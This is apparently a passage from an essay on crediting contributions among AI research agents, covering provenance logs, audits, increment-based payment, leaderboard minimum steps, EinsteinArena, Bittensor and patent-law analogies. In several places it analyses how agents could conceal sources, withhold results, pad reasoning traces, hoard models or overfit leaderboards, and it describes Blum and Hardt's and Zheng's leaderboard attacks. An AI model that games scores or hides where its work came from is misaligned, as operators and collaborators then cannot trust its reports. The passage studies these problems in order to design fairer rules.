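A log of what an agent reads has the opposite fault of including too much. In AgentRxiv, it would list all five papers from the server that a laboratory reviewed before writing its own, whether or not any of them helped. Full transcripts are more informative. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, released all the raw dialogues of agents that obtained new results on five mathematical problems, along with the proofs and the code that checks them. An auditor can search such transcripts for the point where an idea first appears. But there can be a lot to search. The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* exchanged about 9,500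 messages in their chat rooms alone.

Similarity tests are easy to run, but their results depend heavily on the threshold. Agora's server turned each description into a list of numbers and grouped descriptions whose similarity exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the largest group held more than a third of all activity. At the default of 0.90, it would have held about 8%, partly because descriptions that quoted slightly different scores no longer matched. A payment based on such a test could therefore depend on how an agent worded its summary.

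A hashed timestamp is good evidence of priority and doesn't rely on anyone's description. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If an agent publishes the fingerprint today and the file next month, anyone can then confirm that the file existed today. But timestamps can make withholding worse. If the operator rewarded the earliest one, A could register the lemma, keep it private, and claim the reward when another agent published the same lemma. The operator should therefore date an agent's claim from when others could read the result.

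A timestamp also doesn't show how the agent got its result. In *Traxia*, Dogah (2026) objects to blockchain-based publishing systems because a cryptographically sealed document can still hide arbitrary reasoning. Traxia is a design for a publishing system in which every paper must include a step-by-step reasoning trace and every agent signs its work. Dogah acknowledges that scoring traces for completeness creates a new problem, because agents can pad them with empty steps. He proposes having reviewers look for padding and penalizing those who vouch for it, but there are no results yet.

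### Declaring, auditing and settling

*Clarus* treats an agent's account of its own contribution as an initial claim, to be revised based on evidence. Before a phase of a project begins, the agents declare what they expect to contribute, and the system computes provisional shares, which it updates after assigning the tasks. Each agent then submits its result with logs, supporting evidence and a statement of what it did.

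The audit compares that statement with the evidence. It may use fixed rules (such as checking that the program ran and the references exist), a language model that judges quality, or a comparison of several independent answers to the same task. It produces a score, a list of problems and a signal to continue, warn, replan or call a human. After the audit, the agents renegotiate their shares by voting, by taking turns or through an arbitrator. The settled shares affect each agent's reputation and its chances of joining later projects.

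In the one case study, eight agents carried out 30 tasks to produce a paper about a new benchmark. During the experiments, the audit found that some material had unclear provenance and too little evidence behind it, so the task was scored zero and the system replanned the phase. The run logged 589 events, 181 of them about credit, and the final credit shares determined the author order. Nobody compared those shares with an independent measure of who had contributed what, so the case shows only that the procedure runs from start to finish. The paper reporting this case study lists collusion, false claims and fabricated results among the problems it has not solved.

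An audit could be quite precise in Case 2. If C's proof is formal, a program can check whether it calls A's lemma, and an auditor can compare any lemma C presents as its own with those already on the record. A constant or a hint would be much harder to trace.

*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) focuses more on the citation itself. It is a specification, with working software, for a permanent record of what a community of agents publishes. Nobody can change an entry after publication, and a correction is a new entry that identifies the one it replaces. Each entry lists its date and publisher, as well as its authors if the publisher did not write the content. A citation can point to a single sentence or one cell of a table. In Case 1, C could cite A's method inside the leading entry without also citing the constant that B changed.

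An author must also declare which parts of an entry others may cite as evidence. This makes the chain of evidence clearer, but an agent could lose credit. If A mentions the idea behind its lemma only in a message to another agent, then under the specification nobody may cite that message as evidence. The software can reject a citation whose target doesn't exist, but it can't detect when a citation is missing. Pratt leaves the members to judge whether an entry is honest, and demonstrates the format on synthetic examples.

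### When two agents find the same thing

An agent that doesn't cite an earlier result may honestly have found it independently. Agents that run on the same model have learned from the same data and tend to try the same things. In AutoScientists, five of six isolated agents found the same first improvement. In Agora, 523 pairs of posts from different accounts had identical scores, and in 76% of these pairs the posts came within an hour of each other. Zhang and colleagues caution that some pairs are reruns of a shared parent or different methods that happened to score the same, so the figure doesn't measure independent discovery.

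A match between two agents' results is stronger evidence of copying when agents rarely reach that result independently. Suppose an agent that copies always produces a match. If isolated agents produce one five times out of six, as with the batch size in AutoScientists, a match is only 1.2 times as likely under copying as under independent work, which is very weak evidence. If isolated agents reach some unusual construction once in a thousand attempts, a match is a thousand times as likely under copying.

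An operator can measure this rate by giving the same problem to several fresh agents without access to the record. This is practical for a small change. For A's method in Case 1, each attempt would use about 50 units, more than twice the whole surplus, so the operator could run the test only for a few disputed results.

A log of what each agent read is more useful here than a similarity test. If the log covers every channel and the second agent never opened the first agent's entry or anything derived from it, the operator has good reason to accept that the second agent worked independently. The operator must still decide whether to credit it. Crediting only the first agent to publish, much as patent law favours the first to file over an independent inventor, preserves the reward for publishing quickly. Crediting the second agent too would reward its honest work, but it would also reward agents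 for avoiding the record, which leads them to duplicate one another's work.

### When naming a source costs money

If A's payment comes out of C's reward, C earns less by being honest. Suppose C used A's lemma and owes A 15.4 of its 40 units. C keeps 24.6 units if it names A, and all 40 if it omits A and nobody notices. Even if the operator confiscates all 40 units when it discovers an omission, C does better by concealing its source unless the operator catches at least 38.5% of omissions. A harsher penalty would require C to have a deposit or a reputation it cares about losing. It would also do more harm to agents that the operator wrongly accused after they rediscovered a result independently.

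Penalties for openness can also arise by accident. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, agents founded their own journal. Maier describes a test in which referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If agents were trained using these verdicts, they would learn to leave the limitation out. They could likewise learn to hide their sources if a judge marked down any result presented as building on another.

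Checks that involved the code worked better. The editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each one. The editor then warned the other authors, and less than two minutes later one of them had checked its own paper, discovered that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and retracted it.

The operator could remove C's motive for concealment by making its reward the same whether or not it names a source. It would always hold back 15.4 of every 40 units and give them to the named source, or keep them if there is none. But this rule would also take 38.5% from agents that had used nobody's work. In Case 1, A would receive 36.9 of its 60 units and lose 13.1 after costs. C could also name a friendly agent that had contributed nothing.

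Another way is to let citations add to the source's credit without reducing anyone else's, as Agora's evidence score does. This is easy when the credit is a reputation score or a training signal. When it is money, someone has to fund the extra payments.

The operator can also have the sandbox record everything an agent opens, so that the agent doesn't decide what gets recorded. Logs of other steps already exist. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that records every submission, review and decision in an event log anyone can download. But opening an entry should not be enough to trigger payment, because agents would then stop opening entries and the operator would lose much of the benefit of a shared record. It is safer to use the log to check agents' declarations of their sources and to settle disputes.

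### What a log could settle about Navier–Stokes

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof shows how much such evidence can establish when the parties are companies and people. Gusev and Bernal Neira trace the work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way to make fluid equations break down under a rough outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended it to smooth forces with coding agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-August 2026 they proved that two related systems of equations break down. They posted those proofs on 7 September, the day before OpenAI announced its own result. They also reported a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but did not post it because they had not finished verifying it.

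The two sides' statements don't contradict each other. Buckmaster says people at OpenAI started the run because they had heard of the rival work. OpenAI denies that his prompts to its coding agent influenced the run.

OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours, and converting the proof into a computer-checkable form took another 17. The run must therefore have begun by about 4 September, before the rival proofs were public, so their publication cannot have prompted it. A timestamped hash of their proofs from mid-August could have shown that Buckmaster and Alpöge already had their results, without revealing the proofs.

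A complete log of the run could show which papers the agents opened and where the central idea first appeared. It could also support or refute OpenAI's statement about the prompts if it included the model's training data and the instructions staff gave the agents. An outsider would have to inspect the log, because OpenAI holds the records and has an interest in the answer.

Nobody could tell from a log of the agents' reading whether a conversation about a rival's progress led somebody to choose this problem. Even a full account of that conversation would not establish how valuable the news was. Learning that a problem is close to being solved can save a great deal of effort, although the news contains no step of the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem, has said it will assign credit under its own rules, in a process it calls "deliberately unhurried".

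## Paying for measured improvement, and setting a minimum step

An operator can pay for a refinement based on its increment, the improvement the evaluator measures. Even a complete log of who read and copied what does not show how much a refinement is worth.

### What each agent earns

Under payment by increment, an agent that raises the best score from *s* to *s*′ earns *s*′ − *s*, and a result that doesn't beat the best score, such as an exact copy, earns nothing. In Case 1, A earns 60 for a profit of 10, B earns 1, and C earns 20 for a profit of 8. B can no longer take away A's earnings, as it could when the agent with the latest best result received everything.

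Each payment covers only the improvement over the previous score, so the payments add up to the final score of 81 (60 + 1 + 20). The operator never owes more than the final result is worth. An agent gains nothing by splitting one advance into many releases. If A posts its method in three stages, at 20, 40 and 60, it earns 20 three times, for the same total of 60, even if it posts under three names. An operator that wants to keep part of the value can scale every payment down. Paying five sixths of each increment gives A 50 and C 16.7, which still covers their costs, and leaves the operator 13.5 units.

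In Case 2, payment by increment is no better than giving everything to the latest best result, because C earns 40 and A earns nothing. To cover A's cost, the operator would need a separate rule that passes some of C's reward back to A.

A new line of work that starts behind the leader has the same problem. Suppose that after C has reached 81, another agent finds a different method that scores 75 but could reach 95 with refinement. That agent earns nothing, and the agent that refines the method to 95 earns 14. In the MATLAB contests, Miu and colleagues saw that contestants tended to neglect new approaches that did not take the lead immediately.

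Paying for increments encourages early publication when the intermediate result has its own score. If the costs in Case 1 reflect difficulty, A's part earns 1.2 units per unit of difficulty and C's part earns 1.67. Banerjee and colleagues derived a condition under which agents should then publish at once unless one of them has more than 72% of the team's total ability.

### Market scoring rules

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this form of payment for forecasts. In his market scoring rule, anyone may change a single public probability for an event. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced, so repeating the current forecast earns zero. In the logarithmic version, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8 gains ln(0.8/0.5),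 or about 0.47, if it rains, and loses about 0.92 if it does not.

Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, extended the idea to machine-learning contests. The operator publishes a current hypothesis *w*, such as the parameters of a model, and a participant bets on changing it to *w*′. When the contest closes, the operator reveals the test data *X* and each participant's profit is

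Profit(*w*, *w*′; *X*) = *L*(*w*; *X*) − *L*(*w*′; *X*)

where *L* is the loss, a measure of error. The profits add up to the loss of the first hypothesis minus the loss of the last one, so the operator pays exactly for the overall improvement. If that could exceed the budget, the operator can scale *L* down.

This mechanism has two features that an ordinary leaderboard lacks. First, participants must pay for any change that makes the hypothesis worse, and must deposit enough in advance to cover their largest possible loss. Second, nobody sees the test data before the close, so nobody can tune a change to it. A change that only looked good on the training data would lose money. However, every participant needs money to stake, so Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving vouchers to the first ones to join. Agents also have to wait until the close to learn what they have earned.

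Abernethy and Frongillo offered the mechanism as an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which paid $1 million for predicting film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. An improvement of 9.9% would have earned nothing, and one of 20% would have earned no more than one of 10%. Paying for each increment avoids both problems, although with a minimum step, an improvement smaller than the step still earns nothing.

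### Adding a minimum step

B's one-point improvement is worth the one unit that the operator pays for it. But a gain that small may be due to luck, and if agents can earn small sums for almost no work, they may spend their time looking for minor tweaks. The operator can therefore set a minimum step, the smallest improvement that earns any credit.

With a step of 5, B earns nothing in Case 1. The operator measures C's result from 60, the last score that earned a reward, so C earns 21. The total is still 81, but C now receives the point that B added.

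If the operator measured from the latest score instead, twenty tweaks of one point each could raise the score from 60 to 80 without anyone earning anything. Measuring from the last rewarded score prevents this, but it gives all the credit to whichever agent crosses the step. This brings back withholding, this time by agents that refine earlier results. Suppose an agent has found a gain of 3 points. If it posts the gain, a rival can copy it, add 2 and collect the reward for all 5. The agent does better to keep the gain private until it has found another 2 points, and meanwhile nobody can build on it.

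The operator could remove this motive by waiting until the score crosses the step and then paying each agent for its own part, here 3 and 2. But then B would also receive its unit as soon as C posted. That is acceptable if the operator set the step only to filter out noise, because the later gain shows that the progress was real, but not if the operator wants to discourage tweaking.

### Noise, and luck among many submissions

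If the evaluator gives a slightly different score each time, an exact copy beats the original about half the time. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An agent that resubmits the leading entry 100 times will get a best score about 1.25 points above the entry's true score, a larger gain than B's. The operator can shrink the error by evaluating each new leader several times and averaging the scores.

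Averaging does not help when agents tune their work to a fixed test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Zheng (2015) simulated this attack on 1,000 questions in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, and the attacker's score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The attacker would still get only half of any new questions right.

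Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder algorithm, is a leaderboard with a minimum step η:

1. Set the best loss so far to infinity.
2. Compute the new submission's loss on the test set, for instance the share of wrong answers.
3. If it is lower than the best loss by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

An agent whose submission doesn't improve on the best loss by at least the minimum step, η, learns only that it fell short. The best loss can improve by a full step only about 1/η times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of feedback, and the agent has few chances to exploit accidents of the test set. With *n* test questions and *k* submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that for a suitable η the published best loss is very likely to be within about (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup> of the true best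 loss. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error of about √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack with 4,000 test labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small.

Zheng's formula sets the step η at about the cube root of *M* log *k*/*n* if one participant may hold *M* accounts. Ignoring the logarithm, a step of 10 percentage points requires 1,000 questions, and a step of 1 point requires a million. The laboratories in AgentRxiv used 500 questions, which would require a step of at least 12.6 points. The first laboratory's 40 papers raised accuracy by only 8 points in total, so they would have earned nothing. The formula is meant to withstand any sequence of submissions, including deliberate attacks, so an operator with honest agents can choose a smaller step.

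Extra accounts weaken the protection because each one receives its own feedback. Ten accounts require a step about 2.2 times as large, and if a participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder is no better than an ordinary leaderboard. An operator that pays by increment can avoid this by running a single Ladder for the whole research record and publishing only the overall best score. The agents then have to test unfinished work on their own data.

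Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates the minimum step by comparing the new entry with the leader question by question. If the new entry corrects *a* of the leader's wrong answers but gets *b* wrong that the leader got right, it becomes the new leader when *a* − *b* is larger than about √(*a* + *b*). On a test of 500 questions, an entry that corrects 20 answers and gets 10 new ones wrong passes, with a gain of 2 points. An entry that corrects 10 and gets 7 new ones wrong fails. The rule is a rough check on whether a gain is real, and a tweak can pass it by correcting two answers and getting no new ones wrong, which is a gain of 0.4 points.

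It can also be attacked. Zheng starts with a list of half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each submission. Every swap that corrects two answers passes, so the score climbs steadily.

In real contests, the differences between top entries can be smaller than the noise. Blum and Hardt studied 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. They compared the leading submission with each of the next nine on separate data. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader. A credit rule that paid for the gap between second place and first would have paid for a difference indistinguishable from luck.

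### Scores near a ceiling

A fixed step becomes too strict as the score approaches its maximum. If the maximum is 100 and the step is 5, no agent can earn anything once the score has passed 95, even though going from 96 to 99 would remove three quarters of the remaining error. The operator can instead require each result to remove at least a set fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 10%, the minimum step is 4 points when the best score is 60 and 0.4 points when it is 96.

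The operator could also pay for each proportional reduction in error, using logarithms so that the payments still add up. If the maximum score in Case 1 is 100, the error falls from 100 to 40, then to 39, then to 19. Dividing the 81 units in proportion to the logarithms of these reductions gives A 44.7, B 1.2 and C 35.1. C's refinement now earns much more, but A loses 5.3 after costs. The choice of scale therefore affects who makes a profit, even when the scores are the same.

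In open research, the operator usually doesn't know how much improvement is possible, so it can judge whether a new gain is small only by comparing it with past gains.

### EinsteinArena: eleven records of very different sizes

EinsteinArena, a platform Together AI launched in March 2026, lets anyone's AI agents work on open mathematical problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a verifier that scores each solution, a leaderboard that shows every agent's best one, and a forum where agents can discuss what worked and what failed. Agents can run the public verifier themselves before submitting, and there are usually no hidden test data to overfit.

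To take first place, a solution must beat the leader by a minimum step, which the organisers set separately for each problem. They wanted the step small enough to encourage refinement, but large enough that trivial changes and rounding differences would not produce a new leader.

The best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In dimension 11, the record was 593. Agents tried to place 594 spheres and were scored on the total overlap, with zero meaning a valid arrangement. For a long time the best score stayed around 0.156, while several agents made small improvements to the same arrangement. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that an agent called alpha_omega_agents then cut the score to 0.0119 on 8 April with a new arrangement.

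Other agents refined that arrangement. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, optimised a smoother function in place of the official score and reduced the loss to about 10<sup>−50</sup>. It then noticed that the products between the sphere positions were nearly whole numbers and rounded them, which produced an exact arrangement of 594 spheres. The organisers had to raise the verifier's precision to 80 digits because ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to distinguish a valid arrangement from an invalid one. Agents later extended the construction to 600 spheres, and a new construction reached 604 by 11 April.

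If an operator paid by increment, the division of credit for the 594 spheres would depend heavily on the score. If the operator paid for reduced overlap, alpha_omega_agents would earn about 92% of the reward for going from 0.156 to zero. KawaiiCorgi's final rounding would earn almost nothing, and any workable minimum step would reject it, even though the new record required it. If the operator paid for the number of spheres in a valid arrangement, KawaiiCorgi would earn the whole reward, and alpha_omega_agents, like A in Case 2, would earn nothing. An operator could combine the two by paying for reduced overlap and adding a fixed reward for the first exact solution.

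By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 of the platform's 15 problems. The size of the gains varied enormously:

| Problem | Earlier record | New record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | 593 | 604 | 11 |
| Prime number theorem | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 0.07361 |
| Flat polynomials (lower is better) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 0.06 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | 0.0016 |
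| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380871 | 0.000005 |
| 50 points spread over a sphere | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.0000002 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 0.00000012 |

A fixed minimum step of 0.001 on every problem would reject six of the 11 records, and a step of 0.5% of the earlier record would reject eight. The percentage rule would wrongly reject the record for the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. Many agents contributed to that new bound by sharing methods and describing the function in finer detail. Rejecting the Erdős record would also be a mistake. Its gain of five millionths was evidently hard to achieve, since more than ten agents submitted 22 different constructions and none could beat the solution of Together AI's own agents.

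The circles and the points on a sphere are less clear. A gain in the seventh decimal place could come from a better arrangement or from calculating the old one more precisely. The operator could check by running a standard numerical optimiser on the leading entry. Anyone who copies the entry could get the same gain as the optimiser, so the minimum step should be larger than that. The operator could also post the optimised version, which would leave no easy gains for agents that only make small adjustments.

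Bianchi and colleagues worry that the leaderboard may lead agents to chase quick gains and avoid approaches that take longer to produce a score. They also point out that agents competing for first place had to share information that helped their rivals. No money was at stake, since EinsteinArena rewards agents only with a place on the leaderboard. If owners were paid for measured improvements, they might tell their agents to share less.

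### The MATLAB contests: small gains as an attraction

The MATLAB contests had no minimum step. Gulley argues that tweaking drove them, because newcomers could improve the leading program without understanding its algorithm, and authors who lost the lead worked hard to win it back. An abstract published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reports that new and reused code both raised a contribution's chance of a top rank, and that reuse had twice the effect.

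On the scale that Miu and colleagues used, a minimum step of 0.001 would have accepted the average successful leap and rejected the average tweak, even though tweaks together gained more than leaps did. Four average tweaks in a row would have added up to more than the minimum, but the whole reward would have gone to whoever posted the fourth, so contestants would have had good reason to hold back the first three.

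AI agents don't need quick successes to keep them working, so an operator would lose less by discouraging tweaks than MathWorks would have.

MathWorks did limit copying in another way. From 2004, contestants could see neither scores nor other people's code on the first day. On the second day they saw only how their own entries ranked, and from the third day everything was public. This protected original work for two days without anyone having to judge which changes were tweaks. An operator could do the same with AI agents, but would lose the benefit of sharing during that time.

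### Bittensor: a margin against copies, and what it encouraged

Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, ran a contest in training language models, and contestants had earned about $5 million by August 2024. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024), the project's own paper, explains the rules. Contestants uploaded their models to a public website, where anyone could download and further train them. Evaluators compared the models on fresh random samples from a large collection of web text, which made it hard to tune a model to the test. The best model received about 96% of the reward.

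A later model beat an earlier one only if its loss was lower by a margin ε of 0.5%. According to the paper, without a margin a contestant could download the best model, change it slightly and win. In the contest for models with 7 billion parameters, the best model had a loss of 8.593, so a challenger needed to get below about 8.550. Because the margin is a percentage, the required reduction in loss shrinks as the models improve.

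The rule compares each model with every earlier one, which can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three models arrive in turn with losses of 1.000, 0.996 and 0.994. The second does not beat the first, because its loss is only 0.4% lower. The third beats the first, but not the second. Each model has won one comparison, so there is no clear leader. An operator can avoid this by comparing each new result with the last score that earned a reward.

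The contest also encouraged hoarding. According to the paper, the most profitable strategy was to have one model in the lead and keep several better ones in reserve, releasing them when a rival caught up. The paper first argues that losses would still fall quickly if two contestants did this, but later calls hoarding a design flaw. It also describes a form of sabotage in which contestants could rescale a model's internal numbers so that it still works almost normally but breaks down when someone tries to train it further.

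Contestants probably hoarded models mainly because Bittensor paid the leader for as long as it stayed in the lead, not because of the margin. A leader earned nothing extra by improving on its own model. Paying by increment would have rewarded each improvement once, when the contestant released it, and a model held in reserve would have earned nothing. Only gains smaller than the margin would still have been worth holding back.

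In August 2024 the project started a parallel contest with a margin of 0.1% and announced a margin that would shrink over time. With a shrinking margin, a contestant whose model is 0.3% better can eventually win, but may have to wait. The project has since replaced the contest with a system in which participants train a single model together. Its documentation, Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA*, attributes the hoarding to the winner-takes-all rewards.

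## What patent law offers: when a refinement earns credit and when it owes some

An increment shows how much a refinement raised the score, but not whether another agent could have found the same change in a few minutes, or how much the refinement owes to the entry it started from. Patent offices and courts face the same problem with inventions, and they decide three questions separately: whether an improvement deserves its own patent, whether it falls within someone else's earlier patent, and how much its maker must pay for using the earlier invention.

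Someone can patent an improvement and still need permission to use it, because a patent is only a right to stop others from using an invention. When one patent covers a basic invention and another covers an improved version, lawyers call them blocking patents, because each owner can stop the other from using the improvement. In Case 1, C is in a similar position because it deserves credit for its idea but owes A some credit for its method. B changed one constant and may deserve no credit.

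### Fleming's diode and De Forest's triode

The best-known blocking patents come from early radio. John Ambrose Fleming invented the diode, a vacuum tube with two elements that detected radio waves, and the Marconi company acquired the patent. Lee De Forest added a third element to make the triode, which was far more useful because it could also amplify signals and generate waves. In 1916 a US court held that De Forest's triode infringed the diode patent, and Marconi admitted infringing De Forest's patents.

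According to Merges and Nelson's *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (1990), neither side would license the other, so for a time nobody used the triode. They write that the deadlock ended when the main patent holders formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919.

Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, disputes this, drawing on archival work by Howells and Katznelson. The court suspended its injunction as soon as De Forest posted a bond, and De Forest and another firm sold thousands of triodes between 1914 and 1918. During the First World War the government protected its suppliers from patent claims. In April 1919, months before RCA existed, De Forest and Marconi arranged for a third firm to assemble tubes for De Forest and pass them to Marconi to distribute. Barnett's account relies on the court's docket and is more convincing about what happened, though nobody can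 say how fast radio would have grown without the dispute. The patents did legally block each other, but they probably held radio back less than is usually claimed.

The courts also took years to settle how far Fleming's patent reached. Barnett reports that a 1919 ruling extended it to tubes De Forest sold for generating waves. In 1922, Judge Morris found in *Radio Corp. of America v. Radio Audion Co* that the triode fell within the patent when used as a detector. The Court of Claims eventually held the patent invalid and not infringed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Marconi Wireless Tel. Co. v. United States* (1943). The operator of a research system needs an answer within hours, so it needs tests that a program can run on the research record.

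### Novelty and obviousness

An invention must be new to earn a patent. Under the corresponding credit rule, an entry that matches an earlier one earns nothing. B passes this test because nobody had posted its constant before.

An invention must also be non-obvious. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told judges to establish what earlier work contained, how the invention differed from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. Judges then decide whether the difference would have been obvious to that practitioner. They may also consider indirect evidence, such as a long-felt need or others' failed attempts to meet it.

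*KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) made it easier to reject a patent as obvious. The patent in dispute combined an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, both of them familiar. The appeals court had looked for a specific reason in earlier work to combine them, but the Supreme Court found this too rigid because ordinary practitioners have some creativity. When a known problem has a limited number of predictable solutions, trying them is probably obvious.

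By this standard B's constant is obvious, because it has only a few sensible values and any agent would know to try them. But an obvious change can be valuable. Halving the batch size is also obvious, and it gave the isolated agents in AutoScientists their main early gain. A tiny gain can also be hard to find, as the Erdős record on EinsteinArena was, and a rule requiring a fixed minimum improvement would have rejected that record. Under *Graham*, the other agents' failure to beat it would count in its favour, and the operator already has their attempts in the log.

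### Rerunning the search with fresh agents

A patent examiner has to imagine what a skilled person would have found obvious, but the operator of a research system can come closer to observing it by restoring an old copy of the record and letting fresh agents try to find the refinement. The procedure below is a proposal, and its success rates are assumptions.

1. Restore the record as it stood just before the refining agent started work.
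2. Give separate copies to several fresh agents, each with the budget that the refining agent used according to its logs.
3. Count how many achieve at least the same gain.
4. Treat the refinement as obvious if more than half of them do.

Suppose the operator runs 20 fresh agents for each refinement in Case 1, and 16 match B's gain but only 3 match C's. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is then 56% to 94% for B and 3% to 38% for C, so B's change is obvious and C's is not. Five runs would be too few, because with four successes for B and one for C, both intervals would include 50%.

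Repeated attempts are expensive. If each attempt at B's change costs 0.05 units, 20 attempts cost 1 unit, as much as the change is worth. Twenty attempts at C's refinement would cost 240 units, about three times the value of the final result. The operator can save money by stopping early. If it only has to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 15%, two matching results may be enough, because two successes in a row are 28 times as likely at the higher rate and two failures in a row are 18 times as likely at the lower one. But even two attempts at C's refinement cost 24 units, more than the whole surplus of 19.

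Giving fresh agents the full budget also has a flaw. An attempt that uses 12 units and gains 20 is worth making only if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. If all agents had the same chance, C's idea would be worth attempting only if it would count as obvious under the test. The same is true of any refinement that uses more than half as many units as it gains. At C's assumed rate of 15%, an average agent would use 80 units for each success, so that rate makes sense only if C was lucky or knew something that the fresh agents didn't.

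A better test gives every fresh agent the same small budget, say 1 unit, however much the refining agent used. This identifies the changes that agents can find with little effort, which the operator wants to screen out. Most fresh agents would still find B's constant, and hardly any would find C's idea. Two or three runs per refinement would usually be enough, and the operator could run them only for refinements that could earn a large reward.

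The small-budget test has weaknesses of its own:

- If the fresh agents' model was trained on later versions of the record, it may already know the refinement. The operator has to use a model from before the refinement appeared. If it does, the test avoids the hindsight that affects human judges.
- Fresh agents of one model share its blind spots. A change that is routine for another model may look brilliant, so the test should include several models.
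- An agent that posts hints while it works makes its own refinement easier for the fresh agents to find. To avoid punishing openness, the operator should remove that agent's recent notes from the restored copy.
- The test depends on a score. For a lemma like A's in Case 2, someone has to judge whether a fresh agent has found the same thing.

Refusing credit for obvious refinements may also stop agents from making them. A company makes obvious improvements to its products because it wants to sell them, but an agent that earns only credit has no such reason. The operator could reimburse agents for the cost of these refinements without adding a profit, or run routine searches over constants itself.

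### How far the first author's claim reaches

The next decision is which later results owe credit to A. A patent's claims define what it covers, and inventors want them to be broad. The main limit on that breadth is enablement, which requires the patent to describe the invention well enough for others to make and use everything it claims.

In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen claimed a whole class of antibodies that help lower cholesterol, but it listed only 26 and a "roadmap" for finding more. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. According to Gibson Dunn's (2023) summary, skilled people must be able to make and use everything claimed with no more than "reasonable" experimentation. Crouch notes on the patent law blog *Patently-O* that the Court regarded the roadmap as little more than "research assignments".

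According to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Circuit's Amgen Decision* (2023), the Court relied heavily on much older cases, including one about light bulbs. In Merges and Nelson's account of that case, Sawyer and Mann found that carbonised paper worked as a filament and claimed all carbonised fibrous and textile materials. Most of these materials don't work, and Edison had to test a great many before he found a suitable part of a bamboo plant. The earlier patent had not made his search any easier.

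Enablement matters even more on a research record, because an agent can write "this whole family of methods should work" with no effort. If such a sentence earned a share of every later success, agents would fill the record with predictions and leave the research to others. The operator should let A claim only what a fresh agent can build from A's entry. It can check this by asking fresh agents to produce a few examples it picks from the claimed range. A would then earn credit wherever its method is used, but predicting further improvements would not give A a claim to C's idea.

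But if A could claim only the exact program it posted, B could avoid infringing by changing a constant. Courts prevent this with the doctrine of equivalents. In *Graver Tank* (1950), the Supreme Court treated two devices as the same if they do the same work in substantially the same way with substantially the same result. Merges and Nelson describe a case very close to B's tweak, in which International Nickel had patented a cast iron with at least about 0.04% magnesium. Ford used less than half as much, and the court still found infringement.

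A credit rule would count B's entry as another copy of A's. If C owes a share of its credit to earlier work, the whole share then goes to A, even though the record lists B as C's parent. This stops an agent from earning credit by placing a tweak between an original contribution and a later refinement, which is possible under rules that reward every ancestor.

A long chain of small changes needs different treatment because the changes can add up. Texas Instruments had a pioneering patent on the hand-held calculator. Later manufacturers replaced the transistors, the keyboard mechanism and the display, and put all the logic on one chip. The appeals court decided that these changes together took the new calculators outside the patent. An operator should likewise compare a late entry with the original as well as with its immediate parent. If thirty tweaks have replaced most of A's method, A's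 share should shrink, even if none of the thirty deserved much credit alone.

In rare cases, a court excuses an improvement that falls within the wording of a patent claim. In *Westinghouse v. Boyden Power Brake* (1898), Westinghouse's claim could be read to include Boyden's train brake. The Supreme Court found no infringement because Boyden had departed from the principle of the earlier brake and solved the problem of quick braking much more simply. Lawyers call this exception the reverse doctrine of equivalents. In 1988, a court observed that the main US appeals court for patents had never applied it.

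An operator could test for such a radical change by removing A's method from the later result. If the result still works about as well, its author owes A little or nothing, even if the author began by copying A's code. C's idea in Case 1 is worthless without A's method, so C still owes A something.

### Why bargaining can fail

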